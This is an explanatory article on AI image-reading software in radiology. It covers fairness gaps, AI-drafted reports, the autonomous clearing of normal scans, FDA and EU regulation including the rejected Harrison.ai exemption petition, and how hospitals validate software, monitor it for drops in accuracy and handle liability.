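Developers can retrain a model to narrow the gaps between groups, for example by giving more weight to the group with the most errors or by removing information about race from the embeddings. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that these corrections worked on data like the training data but often did not carry over to other hospitals. Models whose embeddings contained less demographic information tended to have smaller gaps there. A hospital therefore can't rely on a fairness result from elsewhere. It may also struggle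 to measure the gaps itself, because the records needed to define the groups are often incomplete, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

### Should error rates be equal?

One proposed standard of fairness is that software should have the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, because a sick person should have the same chance of a diagnosis whichever group they belong to. But disease rates differ between groups, and equal error rates then conflict with treating patients with the same risk the same way.

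Suppose the software separates sick from healthy people equally well in two groups, with an AUC of 0.92 in each, and its scores match each person's actual risk. The disease affects 10% of people in group A and 2% in group B. This example assumes normal distributions.

| Group | Risk at which the software calls a case positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
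| A | 20% | 72% | 92% | 50% |
| B, same risk threshold | 20% | 40% | 99% | 40% |
| B, same error rates as A | 4.4% | 72% | 92% | 16% |

With one risk threshold for everyone, the software misses 60% of the disease in group B and 28% in group A, although it works equally well in both. To equalise the error rates, the hospital would have to test people in group B at a risk of 4.4% while sending home people in group A with a risk of 19%. Opponents of equal error rates consider that unfair too, and object that developers can meet the standard without helping anyone, by making the software worse for the group it serves best.

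Unequal error rates alone therefore don't prove either that the software is biased or that the gaps reflect harmless differences in disease rates. In a 2022 reply to Seyyed-Kalantari's team, Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker argued that differences in disease rates and labelling errors in the public collections made underdiagnosis hard to establish. The disagreement is partly about what caused the gaps.

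Poor labels can make a correction harmful. In a hypothetical under-served group of 1,000 people, 100 are sick, but doctors overlooked the disease in 30 of them and recorded them as healthy. The software flags 80% of the sick people and 5% of the healthy ones, as it does in every other group. Of the 930 people recorded as healthy, it flags 45 who are healthy and 24 who are sick, so its measured false-positive rate is 7.4% instead of 5%. If a developer raised the threshold for this group to lower that rate to 5%, the software would miss more of the disease that doctors already overlook.

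## Can software draft reports or clear normal scans on its own?

Radiologists who edit a software-written draft usually finish a report sooner than those who write one from scratch. A hospital group that built its own drafting software studied it in everyday care and found no loss of accuracy. Some software is also certified in Europe to clear normal images without a radiologist seeing them, but the evidence for this use is weaker.

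### What can go wrong in a draft

A detection program marks a place in the image for the radiologist to accept or dismiss, while a draft report describes the whole image in sentences. Aidoc is designing the chest X-ray version of its program First Read to cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. A draft can leave out a finding, invent one or put a real one on the wrong side, so the radiologist has to compare every sentence with the image and then look for findings the draft doesn't mention.

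Invented findings in a draft report are probably easier to catch than omitted ones. In one case in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), the draft mentioned a tube that wasn't there. A radiologist can look for the tube on the X-ray and delete the sentence, but nothing in a draft shows that a finding was left out.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe omissions by a drafting model that Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, built for its own use. The team used the drafts to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Radiologists reported 33 such cases, and the system flagged 24 of them. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant collapse. Radiologists had called eight of these nine small, suspected or uncertain, and a reassuring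 draft might most easily sway a radiologist in such cases.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) compares unedited drafts from a program called MAIRA-X with the reports radiologists had written for the same X-rays. Reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of the drafts and 3.0% of the radiologists' reports. Critical errors were therefore about 50% more common in the drafts, although the paper describes the quality as similar. A rough test of this difference, based on the published confidence intervals, gives a P value of about 0.015. The gap was smaller for less serious mistakes, with at least one wrong sentence in 12.3% of drafts and 11.0% of radiologists' reports.

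A radiologist would correct some of those errors. If editing added no new ones, the radiologist would have to catch about 35% of the drafts' critical errors to bring the share of reports with critical errors down to 3.0%. Catching 80% would bring it down to 0.9%. Whether drafting improves accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many errors radiologists catch. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many reach the signed report.

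### Time saved, and at what cost

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. Draft reports can save time because they leave radiologists less to write. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, a bare label such as "pneumothorax" saved almost no time because readers still had to find and describe the collapsed lung. A pre-filled report cut the average time for an abnormal X-ray from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5.

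*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that time was similarly halved for CT in a small test, from 26 minutes to 13. The radiologists said they had missed nothing in their own careful review, so the test could show faster work but not better detection.

Radiologists saved much less time in ordinary practice at Northwestern. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray readings that used a draft with the same number from the same radiologists before they had the model. The average time fell from 189 seconds to 160 (P = 0.02), and a control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no such change. The radiologists using drafts still typically inserted, deleted or replaced 31 words for every 100 in a chest X-ray draft, and 63 for other X-rays. They chose whether to open the draft, so they may have used it more often on straightforward images.

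Radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports, half from each period, without knowing which had used a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the types of error, including omissions. This is the best evidence here on errors carried over from drafts, but with 400 reports in each group, the review could easily have missed a rise in serious errors from, say, 5% to 7%. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports written with a draft and 16 of those written without one, but these counts include only errors that somebody noticed.

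In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists read each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without, and a senior radiologist revised both reports. Agreement scores averaged 4.30 with a draft and 4.14 without, a small but statistically significant gain. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that at least three of the expert judges preferred the report written with a draft in 52.7% of cases. An error in a draft had to get past two radiologists to reach the patient, which is safer than relying on a single radiologist who is editing in a hurry.

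Companies report larger savings. Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies told Hall (2026) that drafts had improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports (*Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*).

### Aidoc's study of First Read

In November 2026, Aidoc released results that suggest drafts also make radiologists more accurate. In a study the company calls preliminary, specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports on CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. They rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, an American system in which one radiologist scores how much they agree with another's reading. The table gives the company's figures, as published by Imaging Technology News.

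| Measure | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT, reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT, clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray, reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray, clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

That is 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation unless one of the groups was very small. Bias is a more serious concern. The description of the method covers the blinding but not why some cases were read with First Read and others without it. If radiologists chose when to use it, or if only some hospitals had it, the two groups may have differed in their readers or in the difficulty of their cases. Blinding the reviewers does not remove such differences, and the blinding may have been incomplete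 if drafted reports had a recognisable style.

Reviewers can also agree with a wrong diagnosis, because they look at the same image as the first radiologist and may overlook the same faint tumour. Suppose radiologists miss 40 important findings per 1,000 scans and reviewers would notice only 20 of them. The measured discrepancy rate is 2%. Drafts then help the radiologists catch ten of the more obvious findings, but because the text looks complete, they search less carefully and miss ten additional faint ones that reviewers also overlook. The discrepancy rate falls to 1%, yet the radiologists still miss 40 findings. Nobody knows whether First Read has this effect. To find out, Aidoc would need biopsies, later scans or eventual diagnoses for at least some of the patients.

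### What a Breakthrough designation means

The FDA gave First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026. According to Aidoc (2026), the designation is meant to speed up access to technologies that significantly advance the diagnosis of severe disease and address an unmet need. It does not permit a company to sell the device or establish that the device is accurate. Aidoc's designation covers only four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, a small part of what the company wants the drafts to include. Aidoc lists automation bias among the known risks of generated reports.

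Harrison.ai received the same designation for its drafting software in November 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved the device. It adds that only 16% of devices with the designation have been authorised for sale. Some of the others may still be in development, so the remaining 84% is not a failure rate.

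The announcement also reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Radiologists might not have accepted all of these, and the 63% figure doesn't measure how many findings the drafts missed or invented.

### Setting a rule-out threshold

Software that clears normal images needs a *rule-out threshold*, a score below which no radiologist looks at the image. The threshold has to be low so that the software misses little disease, but many healthy people then score above it too. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* describes a program that failed to clear about a quarter of normal chest X-rays, in some cases because it mistook nipple shadows for disease.

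*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a study from 2019, shows that raising the threshold for clearing scans saves more work but misses more cancers. A program scored 2,652 mammograms, including 653 with cancer, from 1 to 10. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 would have reduced readings by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers. Clearing all scores up to 5 would have reduced readings by 47% and missed 7%.

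In the screening example near the start, the reader found 48 cancers among 10,000 women. If the same percentages applied, the lower threshold would miss one cancer for about every 20,000 women screened, and the higher one would miss three or four for every 10,000. Moving from the lower to the higher threshold would mean missing about one more cancer for every 1,000 extra readings avoided. The radiologists' average AUC did not change in the 2019 study, probably because the software removed false alarms along with the cancers, so the AUC alone would not show the missed cancers.

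No statistical rule fixes how much missed disease is acceptable. An obvious standard is how much radiologists would have missed in the same images. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their signed reports and found a discrepancy in 5,289. After two rounds of review, radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, about one for every 700 X-rays. Most were lung nodules. The true rate was probably higher, because nobody reviewed the cases in which the software found no discrepancy.

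The definition of "normal" also matters. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* used a program that scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. The team calculated a normality score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. An X-ray can therefore score as normal while showing something the program was not built to find. The program also did not use earlier X-rays or side views.

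### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

European certification for autonomous chest X-ray reports came before certification for mammograms. Oxipit gained the chest X-ray certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which sends out reports on X-rays it classifies as healthy and passes the rest to a radiologist, according to a Verge story reproduced on thevergetoday. At the time, British regulators required a radiologist to check every decision by a similar product.

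*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The table shows five of them. The last column and the share cleared in Denmark come from the counts in the review.

| Study population | X-rays | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
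|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,090 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 42.9% | 97.2% | 1 in 140 |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

The software in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. The software in Denmark missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal, because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. A safety standard should therefore limit both the share of abnormal images that software misses and the share of cleared images that are abnormal. The Danish result also shows how little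 work such software may save in a hospital. The review reports that 28% of the X-rays there were cleared, but that figure is the share of normal X-rays that were cleared.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is "ready to be implemented in clinical practice". Their strongest evidence is their own team's Russian study, but its figures look too good. The review counts all 260,058 X-rays that the software did not clear as truly abnormal. That would make 45% of the general population's X-rays abnormal, although the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. Many of the uncleared X-rays were probably normal. If 10% of all the X-rays were abnormal, the sensitivity would still be 99.5%, but the specificity would be about 61% instead of 100%.

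The review's pooled sensitivity is 97.8% and its pooled specificity is 94.8%. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the estimate is little help in predicting how much work a hospital would save. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

### Mammograms without a radiologist

Vara confirmed in September 2026 that its software has European certification to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The Next Web reports that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Each country's guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use this mode, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

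Vara cites PRAIM, the large German screening study, as the basis for the certification. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support. Radiologists achieved the study's higher detection rate with the software available, so it doesn't show what happens when nobody looks at the mammograms the software clears.

The company attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks each site's threshold, equipment, cancer detection and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

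### Who would notice a miss?

The first argument for removing the radiologist is that most screening scans are normal. Vara puts the share at about 97% for mammograms. In MASAI's early analysis, radiologists found only about one cancer for every 5,000 examinations with scores from 1 to 7. People tend to overlook rare targets, so a radiologist reading thousands of such images may be a weaker safeguard than expected, and could spend the time on harder cases. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal's team also suggested that giving a case to either the software or a radiologist often works better than having them share it.

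However, a radiologist can notice a problem the software was not built to detect, or see that a new scanner's images look odd. Different radiologists also make different mistakes, whereas a fault in the software can affect every site that uses it. When the software wrongly clears a mammogram, the woman gets a normal result, and the first sign of the error may be an interval cancer a year or more later.

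Monitoring can catch some faults much sooner. If a scanner update lowered every score and the share of mammograms cleared rose from 50% to 60%, the change would stand out within about 400 examinations. A fault that affects only one kind of cancer is harder to detect, because it barely changes the share cleared. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers, software that wrongly cleared 5% of those cancers would lower the count to about 114, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 11 in either direction.

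Radiologists could also read a random sample of the cleared mammograms. If one in 5,000 contained a visible cancer, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. If the rate rose tenfold, the sample would contain two on average, but would still have a 13% chance of containing none. An audit of this size can reveal a gross failure, but finding a smaller one would take many more readings.

Kottler described to Hall a check that takes less work, for software that works alongside radiologists. A language model extracts the findings from each final report and compares them with the AI's output, and radiologists then review a sample of the agreements and disagreements. This check can't be applied to scans the software clears on its own, because there is no radiologist's report to compare. If the software drafts the report, the final version is based on the software's text, so when a radiologist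 overlooks an omission in the draft, the comparison will count it as agreement.

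## What must be shown before and after a hospital uses such software?

Companies must satisfy a regulator before they can sell image-reading software. In the United States, most do so by showing that their product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Regulators do not test the software on each hospital's own scanners and patients, so the hospital has to do that itself. It also has to check whether accuracy falls later, which can take years to establish.

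### What the FDA asks for

American law divides medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Most current image-reading software is in class II, for which the FDA can set special controls such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains the usual route to market, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The company notifies the FDA and may not sell the device until the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to one that is legally on sale and did not need the stricter review for class III. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

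In its guidance on 510(k) submissions for detection software, the FDA recommends that companies describe the algorithm, the data they trained it on and how they established the right answers. The guidance also covers how to test the software alone, how to test clinicians using it, and how to compare the results of both with those of an older device. It does not apply to diagnosis or triage software, which have their own regulations and special controls.

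Showing that a program is equivalent to an earlier product proves little if the earlier product was never much use. Losses could also add up over a chain of comparisons. If each new program could be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth successor could be 10 points less sensitive than the original. For detection and diagnosis software, the requirement to improve readers' performance guards against this, because it compares their performance with and without the software. But a cleared product may still fail to help patients, as LungIMPACT showed for faster chest X-ray reports, or may work badly at a hospital unlike those in its tests.

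### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to drop the 510(k) step for some new products. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software could have launched new products in any of those three classes without another submission. To do the same with triage software, it would have needed an earlier triage clearance.

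The American College of Radiology (2026) lists the conditions Harrison.ai proposed in return. Companies would monitor their software's performance after sale, let hospitals export its results, and sell only to sites that trained their users. Existing rules on quality systems would stay in force.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai makes the case for selling American hospitals a program that checks an X-ray for more than 100 findings. Its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT. The company says that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific, and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also argued that the FDA had the legal power to act because it had granted a partial exemption in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes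 alternative pathway for radiology AI*. None of this shows that American patients fare worse because their radiologists use less AI.

RSNA (2026) opposed the petition. It argued that success with one product does not predict success with the next, because a mammography program and a lung nodule program work on different images, in different patients, and fail in different ways. It also warned that such failures can go unnoticed. Unlike a broken scanner, which stops working, a program that has become less accurate still produces normal-looking results.

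The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright, but wanted much tighter conditions. It argued that a company with a clearance for a chest X-ray program, for example, should not be able to launch a chest CT program without review, because companies might then seek an easy clearance just to get the exemption for harder products. The college also pointed out that the FDA's published summaries of 510(k) submissions are the main public source on how a device performed in testing, and that exempt products would not have one. Hospitals would have to do more of the checking, although American radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for it, and small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

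The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency had received more than 45 comments, and Carey reports that most opposed the exemption. If the agency had not answered within 180 days, the law would have treated the petition as granted.

### Holds and hidden errors

The FDA based its reasoning partly on its own records. According to Carey, the agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one on hold during the review to ask for more information, in each case partly because of problems with how the company had tested performance or with the results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software.

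The FDA takes this as evidence that an earlier clearance does not guarantee good testing of the next product. Harrison.ai, which says the holds were over testing "in most cases", takes it as a sign that the requirements are unreasonable. A hold rate of 100% fits both explanations, and knowing what changed between submission and clearance would help to distinguish them. If companies often had to correct exaggerated results or drop findings that the software detected badly, the reviews were protecting patients, but if they mostly supplied extra paperwork for an unchanged product, that would support Harrison.ai's view. The company notes that the FDA does not systematically track how often products are narrowed during review.

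The 510(k) route can be quick. The FDA (2026) received a triage product from Harrison.ai on 28 November 2025, while the petition was pending, and cleared it 95 days later. But triage software does not have to improve readers' accuracy, and Harrison.ai objects mainly to the reader studies that detection and diagnosis software needs. It argues that the FDA should accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, because clinicians check the output anyway. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion for exempt products that only qualified readers may use.

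Evidence on how readers respond to advice suggests that testing the software alone is not enough. In the study of bowel obstruction in children, the software found far more cases than the radiologists did, but it did not help them find any more. A test of the software alone would have suggested a large gain. Reader studies also have flaws, and running a full one for each of 100 findings may be impractical. A compromise would be to require them for the findings where a mistake does the most harm.

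The FDA also rejected the claim that users can readily see when a change has made the software worse. This matters because one criterion for an exemption is that users can detect such changes before they cause harm, or that the changes would not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The agency gave the example of a suspicious mark on a screening mammogram. The radiologist often cannot tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy, and a missed cancer is even harder to recognise.

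The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) adds that routine testing might reveal a problem only after it had harmed many patients. Both objections also apply to cleared products, whose accuracy can fall after sale too, so review before sale cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

### Updating the software without a new submission

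The FDA suggested that Harrison.ai could achieve some of its aims with a *predetermined change control plan*. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another 510(k).

When a company expects hospitals to buy a new make of scanner, its plan might allow it to retrain the program on images from that scanner and release the update if sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits on a separate set of cases. The limits should be based on the original version's performance, or small losses could add up from one update to the next.

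Harrison.ai replies that the plans do not solve its main problem, because the evidence required for a program that detects many findings stays the same. RSNA wants the plans to be compulsory. They are now voluntary and companies use them inconsistently, so some programs stay fixed while scanners and patients change. RSNA also wants hospitals to be able to request changes to a plan when they find a weakness the company did not foresee.

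These arrangements suit software with a defined list of outputs better than software that writes free text. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### European rules and the date that applies

In Europe, a company needs a CE mark under the Medical Devices Regulation to sell these products. An independent organisation called a notified body must first assess most AI software. The company must also support its claims with a clinical evaluation, keep collecting evidence after sale and report serious incidents.

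The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. That includes nearly all diagnostic imaging software. Manufacturers will have to meet requirements on training data, human oversight, record-keeping, accuracy and monitoring.

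For medical devices regulated in this way, these duties apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year from the original date of 2 August 2027. It also set a date of 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants.

Software already on the market by August 2028 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption keeps hospitals from suddenly losing products they rely on. It also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements, because a redesigned program would have to meet the full requirements.

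Much of the detail has yet to be published. By October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit because the device rules already give equal protection, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

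The rules could also change again before they apply. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry association, wanted companies to follow only the device rules, with the AI requirements built into them. The Commission has proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the move unless the device rules take over the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

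The AI Act also applies to hospitals, which must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. From August 2028, they must assign competent people to oversee high-risk software, monitor its operation and keep its logs.

### Checks before the software goes live

RSNA says that many radiology practices have found AI models performing worse than expected on their own patients. A hospital can check for this by running the software on past cases with known outcomes. These should include cancers that the hospital's radiologists missed and that appeared later, because a test limited to cancers the radiologists found will not show whether the software can catch the ones they missed.

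Even at a large hospital, a local test gives only a rough estimate of the software's sensitivity. If the software finds 80 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%. If those cancers were split evenly among four scanners, and the software found 20 of the 25 from one scanner, the interval for that scanner runs from 61% to 91%. Such a test can reveal that the software fails badly on one scanner, but it cannot distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75%.

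The next step is *silent running*, in which the software analyses new scans while the staff work as usual without seeing its output. This can reveal faults that a test on prepared past cases might miss, such as scans that never reach the software or arrive in the wrong format. A screening unit that sees 20,000 women a year would collect about 1,670 examinations in a month. If the software flagged 10% of them, the unit could estimate the flag rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But those examinations would include only about ten cancers, far too few to measure sensitivity. The unit also has to decide beforehand who will review the scans the software flags, because some may show cancers that the radiologists missed.

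To learn how readers will respond to the software, the hospital needs a period of supervised use in which readers record their own answers before they see the output, at least for a sample of cases. Running the software silently cannot show this, because readers do not see its output.

These results also help the hospital choose a threshold, if the manufacturer allows it to. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on another. Matching the recall rate is not enough, because a program that has become worse at ranking cancers above normal images can recall the same number of women but find fewer cancers.

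Once the software is in use, the hospital needs to know exactly which version it is running. The Radiological Society of North America wants manufacturers to document every change and keep old versions available so that hospitals can compare them. The most useful comparison is to run both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version finds 80 of 100 cancers and the new one finds 74, missing six that the old one caught and finding no additional ones. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided change (P = 0.03). If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 100 cancers, the same totals would be only weak evidence of a real difference (P = 0.31). However, rerunning the same cases cannot reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the images came from the old ones.

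The hospital also needs a plan for switching the software off. The plan should name who can decide this and what would prompt it, such as a sudden change in the share of scans flagged. It should also state who would do the extra work. In MASAI, radiologists using AI needed 44% fewer readings than with standard double reading. A screening unit that had cut its staff to match would have 79% more readings to do when it returned to double reading. Without spare radiologists, the unit might be tempted to keep using software it no longer trusted.

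### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

Suppose that the software's sensitivity has been 80% and falls to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of cancers it needs is

[1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² = 137.

At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, it takes about 23,000 screens to accumulate 137 cancers. The table gives the same calculation for other falls. The last column is for a unit that screens 20,000 women a year.

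| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Cancers needed | Screens needed | Time to screen that many women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 528 | 88,000 | 4.4 years |
| 70% | 137 | 23,000 | 14 months |
| 60% | 36 | 6,000 | 4 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the unit knows its original 80% sensitivity exactly. If the unit has to estimate sensitivity both before and after the change, it needs about 294 cancers in each period to detect a fall to 70%.

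The unit also has to wait for the missed cancers to appear. With two years between screens, it would have the full count of interval cancers for those 23,000 women about three years after the problem began. Counting earlier makes the software seem more sensitive than it is. If only a third of the missed cancers have appeared, a true sensitivity of 80% appears to be 92%, and a true sensitivity of 70% appears to be 88%. The apparent fall is less than half the real one, and detecting it takes about 278 known cancers instead of 137.

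For some patients, the hospital never finds out whether the diagnosis was correct. A person with a missed lung nodule may move away or die of something else. A pathologist may never learn that skipping an extra stain led to a missed cancer.

Testing more often does not solve the problem. If a hospital runs a separate test on each month's cases at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year even when accuracy has not changed. A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes a real fall in accuracy harder to detect.

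### Faster but less direct signals

Hospitals can monitor the software's scores without waiting for diagnoses, so they can quickly spot a shift like the one after a scanner update. But scores can change for harmless reasons, such as a sicker group of patients, and they can stay almost the same while the software misses more disease. In the screening example near the start, the reader recalled 197 of 10,000 women. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% and the false alarms stayed the same, the number recalled would drop only to 191. Detecting that change from the recall rate alone would take more than 400,000 screens, about 18 times as many as counting the cancers would take.

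A change in how often the software and the radiologists disagree is another early signal. In LungIMPACT they disagreed about something on 30% of chest X-rays. If that rose to 35%, a hospital would have an 80% chance of noticing within about 700 X-rays. It would then have to find out whether the software, the readers or the patients had changed. A stable or falling rate doesn't guarantee that accuracy has held up. If readers come to trust the software more, they will accept more of its mistakes, and disagreement will fall while accuracy gets worse. A hospital can avoid this problem by comparing the software's output with answers that readers gave before seeing it.

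A registry can pool results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs one, Assess-AI, which compares each site's results with national figures. The college wanted the FDA to make any exemption conditional on participation in such a registry, which would also have benefited the college.

Pooling results helps most with faults that hospitals share. Fifty sites that each screen 20,000 women a year would together screen 23,000 in little more than a week, although they would still have to wait for the interval cancers. If the fault affected one make of scanner at five of those sites, the registry would need nearly three months of screening from those five, provided it recorded the scanner. A fault that caused a 10-point fall at just one of 50 equal sites would lower the national average by only 0.2 points, but the registry would still give that site a reliable figure for comparison.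 If a registry uses the radiologist's report as the right answer, it measures agreement rather than accuracy, however many hospitals take part.

### Incident reports and recalls

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE. The American College of Radiology calls it inadequate for radiology AI because it depends on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct finding in the radiology report without filing a complaint. The database therefore records few of the software's errors, and a product may have no complaints because its users never file any.

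Reporting every disagreement would not work, because LungIMPACT alone had more than 28,000. Reports of patterns, such as repeated misses on images from one scanner, would be more useful. RSNA wants both manufacturers and hospitals to report such changes directly to the FDA, since a manufacturer cannot see how its program interacts with other companies' products. The American College of Radiology proposes a separate route for reports from hospitals and registries.

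In the United States, a recall can mean either removing a product from use or correcting it, so a company can recall software by sending out an update. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault. A company that monitors its product closely may have more recalls than one that does not.

An update also doesn't help patients whose scans the faulty version has already processed. Suppose software that clears half of all mammograms has a fault for six months at a unit that screens 20,000 women a year. Radiologists would have to look at about 5,000 cleared mammograms, which would take 100 hours at the 50 an hour assumed in MASAI. If the hospital had not recorded which version processed each image, it might have to check many more.

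### Who is liable for a mistake?

A radiologist who uses AI can make a mistake by following it or by overruling it. In the LungIMPACT trial, 53 patients with lung cancer had AI flags on their X-rays that were dismissed. In court, such a flag could look like an ignored warning. But experts rejected most of the disputed nodule flags they reviewed in that trial, and a fair judgement would have to consider how many similar flags were false.

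The American College of Radiology reports that its members worried about liability under the proposed exemption. The exemption would not have directly changed negligence law, but it might have influenced what courts expect of a careful radiologist. For instance, a court might expect a hospital to have tested a product more thoroughly if the FDA had not reviewed it. That would be hard on small practices, which are the least able to run such tests.

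In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if the patient cannot prove negligence. The patient must still show that the software was defective, and one missed cancer is weak evidence of that because even a good program misses one in five.
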